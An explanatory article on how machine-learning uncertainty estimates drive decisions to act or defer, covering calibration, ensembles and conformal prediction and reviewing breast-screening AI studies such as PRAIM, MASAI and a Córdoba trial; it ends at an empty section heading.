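# Uncertainty estimates in medical imaging, robotics and earth observation: when a model's confidence changes a decision

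## What is an uncertainty estimate, and when can it change a decision?

An uncertainty estimate is a computed measure of how wrong a model's output may be. It can be a probability, a spread, an interval or a set of possible answers. A hospital may file a mammogram without having a radiologist read it because the software estimates the chance of cancer at one in a thousand. A robot arm may stop and ask for help because five copies of its vision network give different locations for a cup. A forest agency may wait for a second satellite image before it sends an inspector because the first deforestation alert had low confidence.

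Deferral means passing a case to a person or a safer fallback instead of acting on the model's output. A deferral gate is the rule for deciding which outputs to act on and which to defer, usually a threshold on the uncertainty estimate. "Stated confidence" is a broader term than "uncertainty estimate". It covers any number or label a system gives to indicate how reliable its output is, including a phrase such as "very likely" in a chat-style model's answer, which may not be based on any calculation.

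Researchers divide uncertainty into two types by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as grain in a scan or a tumour whose edge fades into healthy tissue. More training data does not remove it. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, a review of 130 papers on medical imaging, point out that only a more precise measurement does. This could mean a rescan or a better sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant labelled examples can reduce it. It should be high for an image from an unfamiliar scanner, or for a disease that was absent from the training set. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis*. The two types can be hard to separate in practice. Experts who outline the same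 tumour disagree, and some researchers treat that disagreement as the true uncertainty of the label. Lambert and colleagues doubt this, since much of the disagreement reflects the experts' experience and drawing habits.

Three different numbers are also called "confidence", and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first is a score for a finding, such as a 0.3% chance that a scan shows cancer. The second is the chance that the model's conclusion is wrong. For the same scan, that chance is 0.3% if the software clears the scan and 99.7% if it declares a cancer. The third is the error range of a total. If a map marks 10,000 plots as cleared and each mark has a 90% chance of being right, the expected number of truly cleared plots is 9,000. The range around that figure is about 60 plots either way if the errors are independent, but it may run to thousands if one cause, such as haze over a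 whole region, produces many of them together.

### When to act and when to defer

The rule for acting on an uncertain output is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, dealt with machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn or smudged to make out. Chow attached a cost to each kind of error, to a rejection and to a correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962) set out a simple version in which all errors cost the same, a rejection costs less than an error, and a correct reading costs nothing. In that version the rule fits on one line:

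act on the output if (probability of error) × (cost of an error) < (cost of a review); otherwise defer.

Suppose that missing a cancer is as bad as using a radiologist's time for 500 reviews. The software should then clear a scan only if the probability of a miss is below 1/500, or 0.2%. At 0.1%, the expected harm from clearing the scan is equivalent to half a review, so the software should clear it. At 1%, it is equivalent to five reviews, so a radiologist should review the scan.

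Different kinds of error have different thresholds. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule. For each answer the system could give, it multiplies the probability of each possible truth by the loss from giving that answer if that truth holds, then adds the results to get the expected loss. It chooses the answer with the smallest expected loss, but abstains if abstaining would have a smaller loss. If recalling a healthy woman for further tests is four times as bad as sending a scan for review, the software may recall a woman without review once the probability that she is healthy drops below 25%. A radiologist then reviews every scan with a cancer probability between 0.2% and 75%.

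The simple rule assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes. If radiologists would miss a cancer in 0.1% of such scans, the expected loss from a review is 1 + 0.001 × 500 = 1.5 units, and the threshold for clearing a scan rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, so it is rational to defer fewer scans to them.

The estimate separates higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. Take 10,000 scans that the software would call clear, and suppose that the chance of a miss is 0.05% for 6,000 of them and 1.5% for the other 4,000. Clearing them all produces 63 expected misses, a loss equivalent to 31,500 reviews. Having radiologists read them all takes 10,000 reviews, supposing again that they miss nothing. A gate at 0.2% clears the 6,000 lower-risk scans, with three expected misses, and sends the other 4,000 to radiologists, for a total loss equivalent to 5,500 reviews. If the software could only attach the average risk,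 0.63%, to every scan, that figure would match the overall frequency of misses, but the gate would send all 10,000 scans to radiologists and the total would stay at 10,000 reviews.

So an estimate that never crosses the threshold doesn't change the decision, however good it is. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a review is a fifth of the penalty for an error. A system should then accept a positive label whenever its probability exceeds 80%, and it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%. In the mammogram example, a refined method that lowers a scan's estimate from 30% to 12% still leaves the scan on the radiologist's list. The new estimate might change the order in which the radiologist reads the list, but that is a different decision with its own threshold.

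Costs are often hard to express in one unit, as with a missed cancer and ten minutes of a radiologist's time. Designers can instead set a target for the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases that the gate accepts, or for the acceptance rate, which is the share of all cases that it accepts. They may cap the selective risk and accept as many cases as possible, or fix the acceptance rate and make the selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the cost rule. The best gate accepts cases whose expected cost of error is below a threshold and rejects those above it, choosing at random, if at all, only for ties.

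A gate with a target does not need a true probability if its score puts the cases in the right order, because a set of labelled cases can then show where to place the threshold. A gate built on the cost rule has a fixed limit of 0.2%, so it needs an accurate probability. A method can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### How models produce the estimates

Most image classifiers output a probability for each class. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "benign", "malignant" and "unreadable" become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest probability is usually treated as the model's confidence. A segmentation model, which outlines a tumour or a field, does the same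 calculation for every pixel.

Softmax probabilities require no extra computation, but they are often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small network of 1998 design with a 110-layer network on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. This is partly because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so.

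A softmax output also comes from one fixed set of learned weights, so it doesn't show whether other weights would have fitted the training data equally well. Lambert and colleagues therefore count it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty only. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that the network extrapolates far from the training data, and softmax can turn the extrapolated logit into a probability of nearly 1.

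**Temperature scaling** corrects the general level of confidence. An engineer divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the 84.4% above becomes 62.9%, and "benign" remains the top class. The engineer chooses the T that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the true class), on labelled cases that the network has not trained on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe this as the most popular method of calibrating classifiers, and the widely used programming library scikit-learn now includes it. They prove that it is the only linear transformation of the logits that leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also warn that the network may happen to make no errors on a small calibration set, in which case the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. Requiring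 T to be at least 1 prevents this, because the correction cannot then raise confidence.

**Monte Carlo dropout** is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. In one test, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them extrapolate well beyond the record. The ordinary dropout network predicted an absurd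 value with full confidence. The Monte Carlo dropout prediction was just as absurd, but the repeated runs varied widely, and a gate could have acted on that spread.

The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, which partly explains its popularity. It accounts for about 42% of the 199 uncertainty models that Lambert and colleagues counted in the 130 papers they reviewed. However, it requires repeated runs, which can be too slow for a clinic, and it depends strongly on the share of units the engineer chooses to switch off.

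**Deep ensembles** replace the random switching with separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the same training data in a different order. In their experiments, giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. To make a prediction, the engineer averages the five sets of probabilities. This requires five rounds of training and five runs per image.

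Comparing several outputs for one image can also separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose that five networks each put the probability of cancer at 50%. Every output is equally uncertain, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. If they instead give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but most of the predictions are fairly confident and they conflict, which points to gaps in what the networks have learned. Predictive entropy, a common measure of how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the classes, is one bit in both cases because it combines both sources in one number, as Huang and colleagues explain. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the part due to disagreement. This part, called mutual information, is zero in the first case and about half a bit in the second.

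For quantities such as a distance or a forest's biomass, each of the five networks in the ensemble outputs a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means. The first term estimates noise in the data, and the second measures disagreement between the networks.

Another method, test-time augmentation, runs one network on flipped, rotated or noisier versions of the same image. The spread of the outputs shows how sensitive the prediction is to such changes. No method is clearly best. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a systematic review of 22 studies, found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles were used most often, with mixed results. In one study of breast-tissue slides, ensembles of five networks were the best calibrated on all three datasets. In another, Monte Carlo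 dropout did no better than plain softmax. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, used single networks in their experiments, reasoning that methods requiring more computation do not consistently outperform them. Anyone who proposes an ensemble of five networks for a hospital or a robot should therefore show that it outperforms a single network.

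### Conformal prediction: sets with a guarantee

All the methods so far yield numbers that may or may not be reliable. Conformal prediction takes such a number, from any model, and uses held-out labelled cases to build a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. The rate at which the sets contain the truth is their coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it goes as follows:

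1. Run the trained model on the 99 cases, none of which it has trained on.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, list every class that would score 0.85 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 15%.

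The guarantee follows from counting the places where a new case's score can fall. The 99 sorted scores leave 100 gaps, including the one below the smallest score and the one above the largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any gap. Ninety of the gaps lie below the 90th score, and the set includes the true class whenever the new score falls in one of them. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new case. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, and the set must include every class to guarantee 90%.

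This argument does not depend on the model's quality, so a poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with longer lists. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The list is then a random selection of classes, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. A good score produces short lists for easy images and long ones for hard images.

The same method turns a model's estimate of spread into an interval. For a quantity such as distance, the score is the size of the error divided by the estimated spread. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 1.8, the interval for a new case extends 1.8 times its estimated spread on either side of the prediction. If the model's spreads were too narrow, this widens all its intervals by the same factor.

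The counting argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but cases from a new scanner, another season or a clinic where the disease is more common may not. Such a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a model and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift. The guarantee no longer holds under such a shift, as happened with tissue slides from new hospitals.

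Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, so sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. In a less extreme example from dermatology, Mehrtens and colleagues report coverage of 92% for white patients, who make up 95% of the data, and 62% for black patients, who make up the other 5%. It is impossible in general to guarantee coverage for every individual case, but it can be guaranteed for chosen groups if each has its own calibration cases. These are scarce for the rare conditions where they would matter most.

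The 90% is also an average over possible draws of the calibration set. With 99 cases, the long-run coverage of any one calibrated system is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, though sometimes further off. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, it is usually between 88% and 92%.

Some medical studies have used conformal sets to decide when to defer, acting on a case only when its set contains a single class. Mehrtens and colleagues call this a mistake because coverage does not control selective risk, which here is the error rate among single-class sets. Their example is a two-class task with 90% coverage. The sets could be 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong single answers and 10% both classes, which gives a selective risk of about 11%. They could also be 90% both classes and 10% wrong single answers, which gives a selective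 risk of 100%. With only two classes, a set that contains both also doesn't help a doctor choose between them.

### How researchers test an estimate

Researchers test uncertainty estimates by comparing them with the model's errors, because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a scan. The common measures assess different properties of the estimates.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. As Guo and colleagues put it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

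expected calibration error = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%, a gap of 5 percentage points. For the other 40, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 10 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. Guo and colleagues measured an error of 16.5 points for a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3 points.

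Error detection measures whether wrong outputs have higher uncertainty than right ones. It is usually summarized by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Lambert and colleagues warn against using it to rank different models, because each model makes different errors. A weak model with many easily detected errors can have a higher AUROC than a strong model with a few subtle ones.

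A plot of selective risk against acceptance rate comes closest to measuring what matters for the decision. Researchers order the cases from most to least certain, accept a growing share and record the selective risk, which is the error rate among the accepted cases. For example, if a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and 20 of them fall among the 800 most certain cases, the selective risk is 2.5% at an acceptance rate of 80%. If the confidence score were unrelated to the errors, the selective risk would stay near 10% at every acceptance rate. If the score ranked every correct case above every error, the risk would be zero up to an acceptance rate of 90%. The errors that remain among accepted cases are silent failures, which are wrong outputs with high confidence that trigger no check. Much of the literature calls the acceptance rate "coverage" and the plot a risk-coverage curve, but this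 coverage is easily confused with the coverage of conformal sets. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger and colleagues (2022) rank methods by the area under this curve, which depends on both the model's accuracy and how well it orders the cases. They also object to studies that mix tests of calibration with tests of error detection without explaining why.

Two hypothetical models for a two-class task show how much the measures can differ. Both are right on 80% of cases. One reports 80% confidence on every case, while the other reports 99% on the cases it gets right and 98% on those it gets wrong.

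| Measure | 80% on every case | 99% when right, 98% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 18.8 points |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Selective risk at 80% acceptance | 20% | 0% |
| Conformal sets, target 90% | both classes on every case | the correct class alone on 80% of cases, both classes on 20% |

The model with a constant 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to defer one case before another. The other model is badly overconfident, yet a gate at 98.5% would catch all its errors. Both models' conformal sets contain the truth in every case, so the sizes of the sets distinguish the models but coverage does not.

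Recalibration can therefore lower the overconfident model's scores to a realistic level, which matters for a cost rule with a fixed limit, but it cannot create an ordering where there is none. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the cases exactly when there are two classes, and can reorder some of them when there are more. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured the gap between real gates and an ideal one that accepts cases in exact order of correctness, and found that order-preserving calibration methods do little to close it. They trace the gap to noise in the data, limits of the model, errors in the ranking, too few samples, and flaws of implementation or shifts in the data. To improve the ranking, a method must use information about the image that the original score leaves out.

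All of these measures are harder to use when the threshold is low. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal bins, so all predictions with an error probability between 0 and 6.7% share one bin. A model can have a small expected calibration error and still estimate a 0.1% risk for scans whose true risk is 1%, which puts them on the wrong side of the 0.2% limit in the mammogram example. Counting errors directly takes a large sample. Even if a gate accepts 1,500 representative cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on its selective risk is still 0.2%.

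## Can an AI system decide the scans it is sure of and leave the rest to doctors?

Breast screening produces enough cases to count even rare errors. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although about 97% of the images are normal. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists are in short supply, so software that could safely clear half of the exams would save them much work.

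### Two thresholds on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed a design called decision referral. A neural network gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. Exams below a lower threshold count as confidently normal, and exams above an upper threshold as confidently suspicious. A radiologist reads everything in between without advice from the software. As a safety net, the software warns the radiologist about an exam above the upper threshold, but only if the radiologist has already called it normal, so the warning cannot influence the first reading.

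The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of exams and tested them on another, from two screening sites not used in development. This test set had 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams, weighted to resemble a real screening population. Working alone, the network found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly classified 91.3% of the healthy exams. The average single radiologist did better, at 87.2% and 93.4%. When the network decided only the exams with extreme scores and radiologists decided the rest, the results rose to 89.8% and 94.3%. A model that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can therefore improve the combined result if it makes most of its errors on the exams it hands over.

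Raising the lower threshold saves doctors more work but means more cancers are missed. The table compares four lower thresholds on the same test set, with the upper threshold fixed.

| Share of cancers the lower threshold was set to keep | Exams correctly cleared without a reader | Cancers found | Healthy exams correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
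| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

These figures come from a simulation in which radiologists accept every confident output, including false warnings. The data included only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had found at screening, so the test doesn't measure performance on cancers that both had missed. The comparison is also with one radiologist, while the screening programme uses two.

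### PRAIM: the gate in daily use

The PRAIM study tested a commercial version of this design, made by Vara, in the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged some exams as normal in the radiologists' worklist and applied the safety net to others. Radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the AI viewer. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. There were 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

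The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters because the researchers did not assign exams to the two groups at random. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in the AI viewer at first. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the normal tag, against 53.3% in the control group. The researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that reweights the exams so that both groups have a similar mix of reader pairs and normal tags.

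The unadjusted figures are quite different. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Only after adjustment was recall slightly lower in the AI group. To check the method, Eisemann and colleagues applied it to a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated difference in detection was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The extra detection with AI is probably real, though a randomised trial would have given a firmer estimate of its size.

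### What the gate let through

The software tagged 154,891 exams in the AI group as normal, and radiologists still read them. They sent 8,032 of these exams to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, a rate of about 0.013%. That is far below the 0.2% limit in the earlier mammogram example. The same number of exams picked at random would have contained about 1,000 of the group's 1,679 cancers.

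The count of 20 may be too low, because readers who have seen a normal tag may look less carefully. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the software classed as normal, or about one in 4,300. Chance and differences between the readers could explain the gap between the two groups. Radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal tags (1.2% against 1.1%), which isn't a sign of careless reading.

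Neither count includes cancers that the software and both radiologists missed. Some of these appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next scheduled one. Eisemann and colleagues left interval cancers for follow-up analyses after two to three years. Comparing the interval cancers that follow normal-tagged exams in the two groups would help show whether the tag itself makes radiologists miss cancers.

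In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored above the upper threshold. In 2,233 of them, a radiologist using the AI viewer had called the exam normal, so the warning appeared. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. About 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That is probably an upper limit, since the other reader might have caught some of them. It is unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

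More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a rise that could be due to chance. Some in-situ cancers would have become invasive, but others would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up can show whether finding more in-situ cancers does more good than harm.

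### From a normal tag to an unread scan

PRAIM did not test leaving the exams tagged normal unread, but Eisemann and colleagues later estimated the effect by counting all of them as normal. This removed the 20 cancers and 1,905 recalls among those exams from the AI group. Adjusted detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall fell to 32.6 per 1,000, 15.0% below the control group.

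This scenario assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on the remaining exams as they actually did. But they would now see about 16 cancers per 1,000 exams instead of six, and might recall more women or fewer. Removing the 59% of exams tagged normal would also save only about 46% of the reading time, because radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on each of those exams and 67 seconds on each of the others.

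Vara had a commercial interest in the result. The company funded PRAIM, according to MedTech Dive, and its co-founder Stefan Bunk is the study's second author. Vara also funded the 2022 simulation. However, the researchers have published PRAIM's anonymised data and code, so others can repeat the adjustment.

In September 2026, Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read all remaining exams. Vara calls its main study, PRAIM, an important evidence base for the certification, but Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different mode of use. Its evidence on unread exams consists of the recalculated scenario and the number of cancers counted among the tagged exams.

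The certified product includes a monitoring system that returns a whole site to full radiologist reading if its equipment or daily performance figures move outside set limits. Vara says this is needed because a model's performance can drift when it meets new hardware, new sites or a different age group. Missed cancers are too rare to serve as an early warning. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women in 20 months, and at the study's average rates, the exams tagged normal there would include about four cancers that radiologists could find. A rise to eight would be hard to distinguish from chance. Once nobody reads these exams, the cancers would also be found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. The monitoring therefore has to rely mainly on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the share of exams tagged normal.

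### Does a separate uncertainty score help?

Vara's software uses the suspicion score as its measure of confidence. In the Netherlands, Verboom and colleagues (2025) instead gave each exam a probability of malignancy and a separate uncertainty score. If the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to clear the exam or recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

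*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports results from 41,469 past exams of 15,522 women. The researchers set the thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The software was certain about 38% of exams, which left radiologists with 61.9% of their usual reading. The strategy would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for standard double reading. The AUROC, which here measures how well the malignancy score separates cancers from healthy exams, was 0.96 for certain exams and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

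A higher AUROC among the exams a model is sure of does not by itself show that the uncertainty score adds information. Discarding exams with middling prediction scores leaves mostly those with very low or very high scores, which are easier to separate. In the 2022 German simulation, doing this raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.982 without a separate uncertainty score.

The measure that Verboom and colleagues chose was the entropy of the averaged malignancy probability for the most suspicious region of the images. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, entropy in bits is

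H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. Because entropy depends only on *p*, a limit on entropy is the same as two limits on probability. For example, accepting only exams with an entropy below 0.47 means accepting those with a probability below 10% or above 90%. This is the decision-referral design with the added restriction that the two limits must be equally far from 50%. Missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman have very different consequences, so choosing the two limits separately would usually be better.

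Verboom argues that a malignancy probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. But an overconfident probability also has misleadingly low entropy. Averaging several outputs may improve the probability, and a score for the most suspicious region may give different information from a score for the whole exam, but taking the entropy of the result adds nothing further. The researchers would need a measure such as the mutual information described earlier to learn whether the outputs disagreed.

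Three published examples fit this reading, though they are too few to settle it. All three women had cancer, and the software on its own would have recalled none of them. It gave them malignancy scores of 30, 40 and 44, with entropies of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. Probabilities of 30%, 40% and 44% would give different entropies, so the scores and entropies evidently use different scales, but they rise together. The gate would have sent the second and third women to radiologists. It classed the first as certain, so the software would have cleared a carcinoma in situ that one of the two original radiologists had caught. This was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid strategy would have missed because of the software's decision.

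The strategy also gives the software more authority than Vara's does. The software would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggests that radiologists could also review the exams the software would recall. This would add little to their workload, because only about 24 women in every 1,000 are recalled.

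### Leaving low-risk exams unread

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, more directly tested leaving exams unread. Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) assessed 31,301 women's exams using two strategies. In the standard one, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other, software called Transpara sorted the exams by risk. Nobody read the low-risk ones, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The trial's registry entry on CenterWatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, lists a plan for people to read only exams with a score above 7. Because every exam also went through standard reading, the researchers could count the cancers that the AI strategy missed without leaving any woman's exam unread.

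*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, reports that an AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. About the same share of recalled women had cancer under the AI strategy as under standard reading. The AI strategy missed 11 cancers, compared with 54 for standard reading. For 10 of those 11, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so these were probably hard to see.

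The rise in recall is a reason to be cautious about simulations. The Córdoba group had earlier simulated a similar strategy on stored exams made with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the strategy reduced reading by 72.4% and recalls by 16.7% in that simulation. In the new trial, reading of tomosynthesis exams fell by 65.5%, but recall did not change significantly, and in ordinary mammography it rose. Readers in the trial also had the software's help with the exams they read, so the gate is only part of the explanation. PRAIM's estimate of 15% fewer recalls comes from the same kind of simulation and warrants the same caution.

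Results also depend on the choice of software and threshold, as a simulation in Norway shows. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the simulation, which used 30,724 stored tomosynthesis exams. A similar gate would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In PRAIM's AI group, the exams tagged normal contained 1.2% of the cancers found.

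### Why low risk is not the same as a low chance of error

A risk score must be an accurate probability for the individual woman to give the chance that clearing her exam is a mistake. Screening scores often don't meet this requirement. Some only rank exams from least to most suspicious, and even a score that is accurate on average can be wrong for a particular kind of exam.

A network gives a low score when it detects little that resembles cancer. That happens when the breast is healthy, but it can also happen when dense tissue hides a tumour, the image leaves out part of the breast, or the tumour looks unlike those in the training data. In the last three cases, the chance of error is high despite the low score. Entropy does not help identify them, because a very low probability always has a low entropy.

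The average over all cleared exams can hide such a group. Suppose 5% of the exams tagged normal in PRAIM carried a one in 1,000 chance of a detectable cancer and the other 95% a one in 12,000 chance. The overall rate would still be about one in 7,700. A programme would have to count misses separately by breast density, scanner and age to find the problem. With only 20 cancers, each count would be very small.

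Low prevalence also makes a poor method of selecting scans for the AI to decide look good. With six or seven cancers per 1,000 women, calling every mammogram normal without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. It is more useful to compare the number of cancers in the selected scans with the number expected in a random selection of the same size, which in PRAIM was about 50 times higher.

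An exam can also have a high risk of cancer and a low chance of error. In the Dutch study, exams that the software classified with certainty contained 9.8 cancers per 1,000, slightly more than the 8.6 among uncertain exams, because the certain group included the exams it marked for recall with high confidence.

### MASAI and interval cancers

The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It used AI more cautiously, since a radiologist still read every exam. One radiologist read the low-risk exams and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 44% less reading and 29% more cancers detected with AI support.

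After two years of follow-up, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Their ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial makes a large increase unlikely but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. These results support using a risk score to decide which exams need a second reader. They are weaker evidence for removing the first reader as well, because that reader could catch some of the software's errors.

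### What it costs to refuse a case

In European breast screening, deferral adds little work because the exam goes to radiologists who would have read it anyway. It is a greater burden where the reviewer is far away or already overloaded. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system checked the photographs for damage caused by diabetes. It did not grade photographs that fell below its quality standard.

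In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made it difficult to take good photographs. The study protocol required nurses to refer patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist, so someone with healthy eyes could have to travel to another hospital and lose a day's work. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs, and were frustrated when the system rejected images they felt able to read themselves.

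The strict image-quality standard reduced the risk of a wrong grade, but image quality is only loosely related to the chance of an error. A slightly blurred photograph may still show clearly that a patient needs treatment. Because specialists were hours away, the clinics had reason to accept more imperfect images than a hospital with a specialist on site, or to let a trained nurse decide borderline cases.

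## Do doctors and AI agents decide better when they are shown a model's uncertainty?

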